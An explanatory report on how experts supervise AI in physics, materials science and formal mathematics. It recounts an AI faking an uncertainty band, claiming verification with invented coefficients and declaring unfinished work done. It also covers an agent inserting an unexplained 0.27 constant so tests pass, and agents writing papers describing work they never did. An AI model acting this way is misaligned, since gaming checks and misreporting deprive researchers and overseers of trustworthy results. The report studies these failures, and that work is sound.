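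A later plot included a band showing the uncertainty in the prediction. Schwartz had told Claude to build the band by varying three parts of the calculation. Claude left out one of them because it made too much difference, then smoothed the curve. Schwartz's essay doesn't explain how he discovered this, except to say that the plots were "too good". The correct plot in the final paper looks similar to the faked one, so a reader couldn't have identified the fake by eye.

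He also asked Claude to confirm that its formulas gave the known result when only the first few corrections were included. Claude kept producing documents that claimed to confirm this but used invented coefficients that weren't in the paper. A beginner could have discovered this by comparing Claude's documents with the paper line by line, but might instead have seen the word "verified" and stopped checking.

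The most serious error was in the factorisation formula, and Schwartz also missed it at first. Claude had copied part of the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. The result looked natural, but the jet function, the part describing the jets, was wrong. The usual jet function depends only on a jet's total mass, whereas C depends on how far the particles stray from the plane containing the three jets. Schwartz needed hours to confirm that this was the problem. He then told Claude to derive a new jet function from first principles, and it did.

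Confirming the flaw in this case was no easier than finding it, although confirmation is often the easier task. Someone who suspected the formula was wrong would have had to do much of the physics to be sure, and every later result depended on the formula.

Claude also failed to identify which checks to run, so Schwartz's main contribution to this part of the work was naming the standard ones in his field. Each one exposed more mistakes. Once he named a check, Claude ran it in about five minutes. He thought a student who didn't know how to do it might need two weeks.

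He also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations before checking them himself. This helped, and GPT solved the hardest integral when Claude couldn't. But Schwartz still found a few places where all three systems had missed terms. For example, calculations like this one produce infinite quantities, which physicists subtract along with certain agreed constants. None of the systems did this correctly, and they couldn't account for a leftover constant, ln(4π). Different models also missed many of the same mistakes in the tests with planted errors.

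A case report can list only the errors that someone noticed. The version of the paper dated 7 January 2026 still contains a small one, in a formula that adds up a contribution from each pair of particles:

C = (3/2) × Σ |pᵢ||pⱼ| sin²θᵢⱼ / (Σ |pₖ|)²

Here p is a particle's momentum and θ is the angle between two particles. For three equal particles at 120° to each other, each of the three pairs contributes 0.75p² to the sum, and the denominator is (3p)² = 9p². The formula gives C = 1.5 × 2.25 / 9 = 3/8, but the paper correctly states that C is 3/4. The factor of 3/2 is right only if the sum counts every pair twice, and the paper counts each pair once. The paper's formula for three particles does give 3/4, so the error probably affects nothing else. A reader needs only school trigonometry and a known answer to find it.

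### An expert on familiar ground

Schwartz deliberately chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself. It was the kind he would give a second-year doctoral student, because he could check every step and see where the student had gone wrong. The experiment therefore shows how well an expert can supervise AI in a field they know. It is much weaker evidence of how well a researcher can supervise AI in an unfamiliar field, which is one of the more tempting uses for it.

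He estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. With Claude it took two weeks, including 50 to 60 hours of his own time. Nobody did the calculation without AI for comparison, so the time saved is an informed guess. He writes that such routine work is one of the main ways graduate students learn, and that delegating it "comes as a welcome relief".

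The physicist Douglas Natelson points out in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026) that Schwartz is "not exactly unbiased". Anthropic published Schwartz's essay, which recommends that students buy an AI subscription. Schwartz is also unusually optimistic about the technology, and has predicted that language models will surpass human intelligence within five years (Chua, 2026, *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*). His optimism and his tie to Anthropic make his claims about speed less reliable, but they make his list of Claude's failures more convincing, because he had little reason to exaggerate them.

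### Thirty-three sessions in the wrong design

The cosmologist Nhat-Minh Nguyen kept a more systematic record in *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026). He supervised Claude Code over 12 working days and 57 sessions as it wrote about 2,100 lines of software for predicting how galaxies cluster. An established program called CLASS-PT already does this calculation, so he had reference tests before the code was written and could run them throughout.

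Nguyen logged 15 problems. By his count, the agent solved ten by itself, he helped it solve two faster, and three needed his judgement. The ten were mostly copying and convention errors, such as reading a table of numbers by row when the reference program stored it by column. The tests showed that a number was wrong, and the agent compared intermediate results until it found where the error occurred.

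One of the two problems Nguyen helped solve faster was an unwanted factor of h³. In cosmology, h describes how fast the universe is expanding. It is about 0.7, so h³ is about a third. Multiplying a curve by a third changes its height but not its shape, so a test that compares only shapes will miss the error. Nguyen noticed that the height was wrong.

The longest delay came from a design choice the agent had made early on. The pattern of galaxies contains a faint ripple from sound waves in the early universe, which the movement of matter has since blurred. The agent assumed that the blurring was the same in all directions, but it is stronger along the line of sight than across it. This is because astronomers estimate a galaxy's distance from its redshift, which also depends on the galaxy's own motion towards or away from Earth.

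In Nguyen's formula, the ripple shrinks exponentially, and the exponent is (1 + f)² times as large along the line of sight as across it, where f is the growth rate of cosmic structure. If f is 0.7, the exponent is about 2.9 times as large. Blurring that leaves 80% of the ripple across the line of sight then leaves 0.8^2.9, or about 52%, along it, so no single amount of blurring can fit both directions.

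The agent spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients within this design. Each change improved some results and made others worse, and the errors ranged from 8% to 86%. Nguyen asked it to reconsider whether the design could represent the physics at all, but it kept the design. He then told it that the blurring depended on direction and proposed calculating the pattern separately at several angles. The agent rebuilt the software in one session, and the errors fell to 1–2%.

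Seeing that something was wrong took no expertise, because the tests had been failing all along. Nguyen now suggests that a person should step in after five to ten sessions without progress, a rule a beginner could follow. But diagnosing the fault took knowledge of the physics. This agent had already read the relevant code in the reference program without recognising that it mattered, so he can't rule out that another agent would have found the answer there.

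### The constant 0.27

After the redesign, seven of the nine results passed their tests and two were still slightly off. The agent multiplied part of the formula for the ripple by an adjustable number and tried values between 0 and 1. With the number set to 0.27, all nine results came within 1% of the reference values, and the software passed every test.

Nguyen asked what the number stood for in the theory, or whether the agent had copied it from CLASS-PT. It had no meaning in the theory and wasn't in CLASS-PT. Setting it to zero pushed some results that didn't involve redshift outside the 1% limit, a sign that it was compensating for a fault elsewhere. The fault was that one part of the calculation still used the same blurring in every direction. Correcting that took three lines of code, and all nine results then passed without any adjustable number.

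Nguyen had banned "fudge factors" in his written instructions from the beginning. The agent didn't treat 0.27 as one because it had put the number inside an existing formula. According to Nguyen, the constant would have produced wrong predictions for a universe with different properties, though he gives no figure for the error. The project already included tests with such universes, but they weren't what exposed the constant.

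This example offers mixed support for the validator's dilemma. Asking where every new number comes from could be left to a student or even automated, and Nguyen recommends making it a routine step. But someone who didn't know the theory might have accepted a plausible answer, and would have struggled to find the right formula after rejecting the wrong one.

The totals in the log are less reliable than they look. The ten problems counted as solved by the agent include the insertion of 0.27, which Nguyen had to undo 50 minutes later. The main text credits him with speeding up the fix for h³, while the appendix lists the agent as fixing it alone. The development log didn't record who proposed each fix, so he relied on his memory and on the agent's review of its own sessions. He also stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the log can't show how often his judgement would have been worse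 than the agent's. None of this changes the main finding, because the 33 sessions and the constant don't depend on how he counted.

*Position* describes a similar experience with GPT-5 in fusion physics. An expert building a simplified model of how a thermonuclear burn spreads had to reject coarse approximations that GPT-5 had silently substituted for full calculations.

### Two papers that the original authors rejected

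Schwartz and Nguyen both gave their agents well-defined tasks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested newer models on more open questions. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. Researchers who had spent months on the same questions for the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

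They rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the papers had problems in what the agents chose to test and what they concluded. One agent looked for a way to detect when a model's new data differ from the data it was built for. It tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. A careful reader could spot that fallacy without having done the research, but would need to know the field to judge whether the experiments were a fair test.

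Kirgis and colleagues also had AI systems review the drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the experts' objections. For example, it and the human expert both objected that one agent had hand-picked the character traits it studied. But the AI reviews mixed serious flaws with trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Since both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

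These agents reported their results more honestly than Schwartz's did. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the final papers hid or misrepresented results. Subordinate agents had invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failings. However, the study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, had their own preferred approaches to the questions, and co-wrote the evaluation. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these biases, but the reviewers' objections are specific enough that bias alone is unlikely to explain the low scores.

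### Later results that point in different directions

By October 2026, the best agents had become much better at calculation. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. An expert could solve most of them in about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the problems right, at an average cost of less than $3 each, and 92% without internet access. Many of the problems involve adapting a known method to a new case, much as Schwartz's did, so errors like the ones he found may now be rarer.

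The agents also had no answers to tune their work towards, so a lucky constant like 0.27 is unlikely to explain the scores. But Chandra and colleagues graded only the final number, and a researcher with a new problem has no answer key. After the final runs, they also found that two of their questions hadn't fully specified which conventions to use, so they had to accept more than one answer. They conclude that physics still needs human experts, because someone has to decide which questions to ask and turn them into calculations.

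Agents did much worse on whole research projects. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from American national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a successful one would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents failed it on every paper.

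The AI judge behind those figures was GPT-6 Astra, so the best-performing model graded its own papers. The standard was also strict, since a paper failed if it missed a single item on the integrity list. Even so, the gap between Astra and the other agents suggests that false claims are becoming less common but haven't disappeared. A person who couldn't do the research could still find many of these failures by comparing a paper with its logs.

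### The missing comparison with a beginner

None of these studies shows what a less experienced checker would have missed. Minas Karamanis, the Berkeley postdoc who defended routine work as training, argued in *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (Ergosphere, 2026) that "the supervision is the physics". In his view, Schwartz caught the errors because he had spent decades doing similar calculations by hand, and a student would have unknowingly published a wrong paper.

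This is plausible for the factorisation formula, which Schwartz nearly missed. It is less convincing for the invented coefficients and the skipped steps. At one point Claude said it had finished a stage after completing only 7 of its 14 tasks, an error that someone with no physics training could have caught. The cases also don't show how Schwartz and Nguyen gained their expertise. They may have learned to recognise a suspicious term by calculating, by reading, or by correcting students for years.

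Published accounts also leave out the most important failures, the errors nobody noticed. A physicist who missed the wrong formula would have reported a quick success.

Schwartz's draft of 22 December would make a good test because he has since identified many of its mistakes. Researchers could give it to students who had done such calculations by hand and to students who had learned the subject with AI, allow both groups the same time and tools, and compare which errors each group found.

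## A case in materials science: the A-Lab results re-read by hand

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, had made 41 new materials in 17 days, out of 58 target compounds. Other chemists re-read the lab's measurements by hand and concluded that none of the materials was new. *Nature* published a correction in January 2026, and the paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, claims 36 successes out of 57.

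### How the A-Lab judged its own results

The targets came from the Materials Project, a database that includes many crystals known only from calculations. For each target, models trained on published recipes suggested which powders to mix and how hot to heat them, and robots did the mixing and heating. The A-Lab then had to work out what had formed, since a failed reaction also leaves a powder.

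It relied on X-ray diffraction. A crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the distance d between its repeating layers of atoms:

2d sin θ = wavelength

Diffraction plots show the angle 2θ. Laboratories commonly use X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). At that wavelength, layers that repeat every 4.2 ångströms can give a peak at about 21°. The full set of peaks is the powder's pattern. A powder may contain several phases (distinct crystalline substances), and their peaks often overlap.

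Szymanski and colleagues first identified the phases with a neural network. They trained it on simulated patterns of known compounds that shared elements with the target, and on a simulated pattern of the target itself. They then ran 100 versions of the network on each new pattern, each with a random half of certain connections switched off. The most common output became the prediction, and the share of versions that produced it became the confidence. If two compounds have almost the same pattern, however, all 100 versions could output the wrong one.

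A second program checked the answer by Rietveld refinement. This method starts from an assumed list of phases, calculates the pattern they should produce, and adjusts the size of each crystal's repeating unit, the amount of each phase and a few other quantities until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. One number measures the remaining mismatch:

R = √[ Σ w(observed − calculated)² / Σ w(observed)² ]

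The weights, w, give more influence to the more precise measurements. The program had learned by trial and error, with a reward for lowering R. Szymanski and colleagues report in their supplement that they trained it on eight patterns of a single compound, lithium manganese oxide, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. Together, the A-Lab's targets contained 33 elements.

If the target seemed to make up more than half of the powder, the A-Lab counted a success and stopped.

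### What the chemists did differently

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis on X soon after the paper appeared. Chemistry World (2024) reports that Leslie Schoop of Princeton then offered to work with him on a fuller analysis. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) published the result as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They reconstructed the measurements from the published graphs and refined many of them in the same software the A-Lab used. They don't claim their own fits are definitive.

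The main difference was that Leeman and colleagues also asked whether known compounds could explain each pattern. For example, the A-Lab's fit for a barium zirconium tin oxide left several peaks unexplained. Leeman's group accounted for all the obvious peaks with two known compounds and two of the starting powders, which suggests the reaction hadn't finished.

They found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 compounds they counted as full successes, and many had more than one.

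| Error | Compounds affected | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits very badly, often missing strong peaks | 18 | Looking at the plot |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Comparing two structure files |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a known disordered version exists | 24 | Knowing which atoms can swap places and how that changes the pattern |
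| The compound is already in the literature | 3 | Searching a database |

Three of these errors take little specialist knowledge to notice. The most common one takes much more.

### Compositional disorder

In a crystal with compositional disorder, the atoms sit on a regular grid, but different elements share the same kind of position at random. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the structure of table salt, and their metal atoms are similar enough to replace each other. For Mg₃NiO₄, one of the A-Lab's targets, the Materials Project predicted an ordered crystal in which every nickel atom has a fixed place. In the disordered version, a kind of mixture chemists have studied for years, each metal position has a one in four chance of holding nickel.

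These two crystals produce different diffraction patterns. In the ordered crystal, layers whose only metal is magnesium alternate with layers whose metal atoms are half nickel. The arrangement repeats every 4.2 ångströms, which gives a small peak at about 21°. In the disordered crystal, a quarter of the metal atoms in every layer are nickel on average, so all the layers scatter X-rays equally. Reflections from neighbouring layers then cancel at that angle, and the peak disappears.

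Leeman and colleagues point out that the A-Lab's pattern has no such peak. They also used the size of the crystal's repeating unit to estimate its composition. The unit measures 4.2140 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide, 4.1718 in pure nickel oxide and 4.2031 in the A-Lab's sample. If the size changes in proportion to the nickel content, then:

share of nickel = (4.2140 − 4.2031) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) ≈ 26%

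That is very close to the 25% in Mg₃NiO₄. The sample therefore had the right elements in the right proportions, but probably not in the predicted arrangement.

A program that only minimizes R can easily overlook a missing peak like this. Suppose a pattern has measured peaks of 100 and 50 and nothing at a third position. One model predicts 95, 50 and 0, and another predicts 100, 50 and 5. With every point weighted equally, R is 5/√12,500, or about 4.5%, for both. The first model gets one height slightly wrong, while the second predicts a peak that doesn't exist, which may mean the whole structure is wrong. Leeman and colleagues argue that an expert therefore has to look at the plot and consider which peaks matter for the claim.

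In other cases, even an expert couldn't have told from these data whether the crystal was ordered or disordered. For MgTi₂NiO₆, the two forms have peaks at the same angles and with almost the same heights. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would show ordering lies at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

The problem began with the predictions. Standard calculations place a whole atom at each position and can't easily represent a fraction of one, so the Materials Project lists only ordered structures, and some of its "new" compounds are ordered versions of known disordered ones. Five of the A-Lab's claimed successes were variants of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

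### How strong the "nothing new" verdict is

Leeman and colleagues concluded that 24 of the 36 successes were probably known disordered compounds. They accepted that the A-Lab had made three compounds as predicted, but other researchers had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. They therefore put the success rate at 3 out of 58, or 5%, and the number of discoveries at zero.

The count of zero discoveries depends partly on the cut-off date. The most convincing of the three was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the only one of the 36 in which the re-analysis found no error. According to the supplement by Szymanski and colleagues, mineralogists described it as a natural mineral only after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper. It is a successful prediction, though not a discovery by the usual standard.

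The larger disagreement is about whether a disordered version of a target counts as a success. Leeman and colleagues say it doesn't, because disorder can change properties such as magnetism and electrical conduction. In many cases, they argue that a known compound explains the pattern equally well, so the team had no grounds for claiming a new one. They don't claim to have shown that the ordered compounds were absent from every sample.

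### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He had no doubt that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples", as Chemistry World quotes him, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

According to its change history, the paper was formally corrected on 19 January 2026, almost 26 months after publication. For the correction, Szymanski and colleagues refined the diffraction patterns manually and checked whether any known phase, rather than the target, could explain the peaks. In 36 cases they could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target. In four others, they couldn't tell the target from known phases by X-ray diffraction alone.

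The published counts differ for several reasons:

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 41 of 58 | Successes that the original paper credited to the A-Lab alone |
| 43 of 58 | Those 41 and two more that people obtained by regrinding a sample or using more heat |
| 36 and 7 | The same 43, which Leeman and colleagues split into full and partial successes |
| 40 of 57 | The original 41 without Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which is missing from the corrected list of targets |
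| 36 of 57 | Successes that the team confirmed manually, leaving four inconclusive |

The two groups of 36 aren't the same compounds. Leeman and colleagues' 36 include the two that people helped to make, while the correction counts those two separately. Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* gives the A-Lab's misidentification rate as 12%, which matches the drop from 41 to 36. But the results for four of those five compounds are inconclusive, so the team may have made some of them.

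The correction also narrowed the claim of novelty. The original paper called the targets "new to the lab", meaning they were absent from the recipe models' training data, and also claimed that 52 of the 58 had no previous synthesis reports. The corrected paper keeps only the first claim and acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets. The copy on PubMed Central still has the old summary line, which credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

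The correction doesn't refute the main criticism, because it counts partially disordered versions of a target as successes. It would count a sample of disordered Mg₃NiO₄ as a success, for example, while Leeman and colleagues would classify it as a known material. The manual work suggests that the A-Lab usually identified the composition and basic structure correctly, but the people who did it had built the laboratory and had a reason to want it to succeed.

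### Who still had the skill

Palgrave and Schoop knew which atoms tend to mix, and they habitually checked claims of novelty against known compounds. Others in the field had this knowledge too. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that many of the A-Lab's products had identical patterns because they were substituted versions of the same compound. At least one member of Leeman and colleagues' team held a fellowship for graduate students, so the re-reading probably also served as training.

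The A-Lab team had much of the skill too. Even for the original paper, they analysed patterns manually when the automated fit was poor and tried disordered structures when they suspected disorder. This makes deskilling an unlikely explanation. Automation bias is more plausible, especially for the 18 very poor fits, which Palgrave compared to the work of a complete novice. But the team may also have thought that rough fits were good enough for a demonstration of automation. The paper also passed peer review.

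The critics needed people who could refine a pattern by hand to expose the errors, and the team needed them to defend 36 of its results. Crystallographers automated much of their routine work decades ago, but enough of them can still refine a pattern by hand. If nobody could, the original count of 41 would probably have stood.

### Software that reports rival explanations

Since then, some of the A-Lab's developers have written part of the critics' method into software. Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025), in *Dara*, describe a program that looks for every plausible explanation of a pattern instead of checking one:

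1. It collects known compounds made of the sample's elements, and removes duplicates and those that calculations suggest are very unstable.
2. It scores how well each compound's peaks match the measured ones, and runs Rietveld refinement on the most promising.
3. It adds further phases one at a time, up to five by default, and stops when another phase barely improves the fit.
4. It groups compounds with nearly identical patterns and reports all the combinations that fit well.

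The program also favours compounds whose crystals don't have to be stretched or shrunk much to fit, since almost any similar structure can match a pattern if its size can change freely. For a suspected new mixed crystal, it can test whether a mixture of the separate known compounds fits as well. When several explanations remain, a human expert has to choose between them or order another measurement, such as an analysis of which elements are present.

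This could prevent many of the A-Lab's errors, but it doesn't settle whether a material is disordered. Fei and colleagues say that Dara isn't meant to determine which atoms occupy which positions, because that requires expert knowledge. They also say that automated laboratories now produce more patterns than people can analyse. Experts can concentrate on the patterns the program flags if there are only a few, but by Leeman and colleagues' count, ordering was in doubt for 24 of the A-Lab's 36 full successes.

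## Formal proof checking in mathematics

Even with software such as Dara, the hardest diffraction patterns need an expert. In mathematics, however, a program can check a whole argument by itself if someone writes out every step in a suitable language. Since September 2026, AI companies have used such programs to support claims about some of the field's most famous problems. People have certified at least one of these proofs even though nobody fully understands it.

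### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. In Lean, the proof assistant behind the recent claims, everything rests on a few basic rules and definitions. The natural numbers start at 0, and each number k has a successor S(k), so S(0) is 1. Two rules define addition:

n + 0 = n

n + S(k) = S(n + k)

These rules don't directly give 0 + n = n, so a user has to prove it. It holds for n = 0 by the first rule. If it holds for some number k, then 0 + S(k) = S(0 + k) by the second rule, which equals S(k). So it also holds for the next number, and therefore for all of them. A textbook might skip this argument, but a formal proof has to justify every step.

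A small program called the kernel checks the finished proof and rejects it if any step breaks the rules. How the proof was found doesn't matter, so an AI model can try thousands of bad ideas and the kernel will reject the ones that don't work. A sceptic therefore has to trust only the kernel, not the proof's author, and can recheck the proof with a second kernel written by someone else.

### The Kepler conjecture

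In 1611, Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space, the share filled by a grocer's stack of oranges. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson, that combined about 300 pages of argument with a huge number of computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't check all the calculations. The journal still published it in 2005.

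By then, Hales had started a project to write the whole proof formally. He and more than 20 colleagues finished in August 2014, mostly using a proof assistant called HOL Light. They proved one part in another system, Isabelle, so people still had to check that the result connecting the two parts meant the same thing in both systems.

The referees were experts, but there was too much for them to check. Formal proof solved that problem but took years of work. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, says that writing such proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. Large projects often use a "blueprint", a map of all the statements in a proof and how they depend on one another. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes software engineers who volunteer at weekends, proving one piece at a time. AI systems can now do much of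 this work in hours.

### The claims of autumn 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had shown that it can. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the successful attempt, and the proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

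*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) found no announcement by 20 September that anyone outside OpenAI had audited the code's axioms and confirmed that it proved the right statements. But mathematicians believed the proof was correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model that it had given roughly 4,000 problems. It warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them and revised 14 others, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. These 17 manuscripts were 2.4% of the release.

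Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that Lean proofs covered only about 42% of the main results. According to a company representative cited in Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, about half of the results came out without full verification.

Mathematicians hadn't confirmed the most famous claims when they appeared. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists several, including a claimed proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. A proof of the full hypothesis in November implied that the weaker form is true, but the October manuscript's argument for it could still be wrong.

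OpenAI also announced on 26 October that a model had proved half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether the equations behind much of particle physics have a sound mathematical basis. Five physicists checked whether about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which outsiders couldn't yet read. OpenAI had chosen the five physicists, so their review was less independent than an ordinary one.

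### How people checked 17 million lines in a day

The largest of these proofs appeared on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. It contains 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared it correct. Mathlib is a large shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean. Their statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and a log by the mathematician Andrew Sutherland describe the checks:

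| What could be wrong | How people checked | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib | Knowledge of number theory and Lean |
| The code proves a different theorem | Two programs compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement | Running a program |
| The proof contains gaps or extra assumptions | A command listed the axioms it depends on | Running a command and recognising the standard axioms |
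| The kernel has a bug | Several independently written checkers read the proof | Running programs, although writing one takes expertise |

Only the first check takes much mathematical knowledge, and experts had done it before the proof existed.

The check for gaps matters because Lean lets users leave some. The word "sorry" in a Lean file makes the software accept a claim without proof, along with everything that depends on that claim. A user can also add an axiom, an assumption that needs no proof. Anyone who added the axiom 0 = 1 could prove any statement. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, Mathlib rests on three standard axioms, and a simple command shows whether a theorem depends on any others. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found only those three.

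Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so one AI system helped check a proof that a related system had helped write. This is less worrying than having one model review another's paper, because the programs that did the checking don't rely on a model's judgement, and dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

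### When 1 − 2 is 0

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number, so 1 − 2 is 0, not −1.

Suppose someone wants to prove that there are positive natural numbers a and b with:

a² − 2b² − 1 = 0

This is true in ordinary arithmetic. For example, a = 3 and b = 2 gives 9 − 8 − 1 = 0. But Lean also accepts a = 1 and b = 1, because it evaluates 1 − 2 as 0 and then 0 − 1 as 0. The statement is true and the kernel has made no mistake, but the proof works for the wrong reason.

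The danger is clearer if the 2 becomes a 4:

a² − 4b² − 1 = 0

In ordinary arithmetic, this would require (a − 2b)(a + 2b) = 1. Both factors would have to equal 1, which makes b zero, so there are no positive solutions. Lean still accepts a = 1 and b = 1 as a solution. Someone who didn't know how Lean subtracts would think Lean had proved a false statement.

The fix is to write a² = 4b² + 1, or to use integers, which include negative numbers. An experienced Lean user would probably notice the problem quickly, but a mathematician who had never used Lean might miss it, because the formula looks exactly as it would in a paper.

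Definitions can hide similar surprises. Roughly, Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s isn't 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function normally has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes 1. A reader therefore has to understand Mathlib's definition of the zeta function as well as the statement itself.

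### Proving an easier problem than intended

A formal statement can also match the written problem exactly and still fail to capture the intended one. One case of Erdős problem 124 is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be made by adding numbers from a list of all the powers of 3, 4 and 7, using each entry at most once. The general problem covers any set of numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

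The problem is easy if 1 counts as a power of each number. The list is then 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. If each entry is at most one more than the sum of all the earlier ones, you can make every whole number. Suppose the next entry is x. For each number d, the powers of d already on the list add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), so all the earlier entries add up to at least x − 1, which completes the proof.

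Without the 1s, this simple argument fails, because the list starts 3, 4, 7, 9 and nothing adds up to 5, 6 or 8. Paul Erdős and three colleagues had posed a harder version in 1996 that left out the small powers, but Erdős omitted that restriction when he repeated the problem elsewhere. In late 2025, Boris Alexeev gave the looser version to Aristotle, an AI system that the company Harmonic had released that October, according to the Lean FRO, which develops Lean. Aristotle found a short proof and wrote it in Lean within hours. Early announcements presented this as the solution to a problem open for nearly 30 years.

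Lean's result was correct for the statement it was given. Erdős's own wording omitted the condition, so comparing the code with his text wouldn't have revealed the omission.

Something similar happened with Navier–Stokes. The official problem, written in 2000, has several versions, and OpenAI solved one that allows an outside force to push on the fluid. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts want to know whether a fluid can blow up without such a force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told him that "the most important problem is unsolved". Others object less to the force, since all real fluids experience one. However, three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can't work without a very contrived force.

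On the same day Alpöge released his Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed to have proved a blow-up with no outside force. A few days later, nobody outside their team had reported checking that the code proved the right statement, and the team hadn't yet released a numerical certificate the proof depends on, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

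### A correct formal proof of a faulty paper

Even if the theorem is right, the written proof beside it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as:

(x − 1)(x + 1)²

At x = 0 this gives −1, but the original expression gives 1. The correct factorisation is:

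(x − 1)²(x + 1)

A model asked to write a flawed proof in Lean corrected the mistake without saying so and produced a valid proof of the theorem. A student who submitted the original proof with that Lean file could claim that a computer had verified her work, even though her argument was wrong.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper has the same kind of mismatch, although Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that its written proof is wrong. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function. The closest results they found in the Lean code need five, which makes the formal claim weaker. In another place, both the bound and the method of proof are different.

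These differences don't cast doubt on the final theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative lemma in her own work can't rely on the Lean check.

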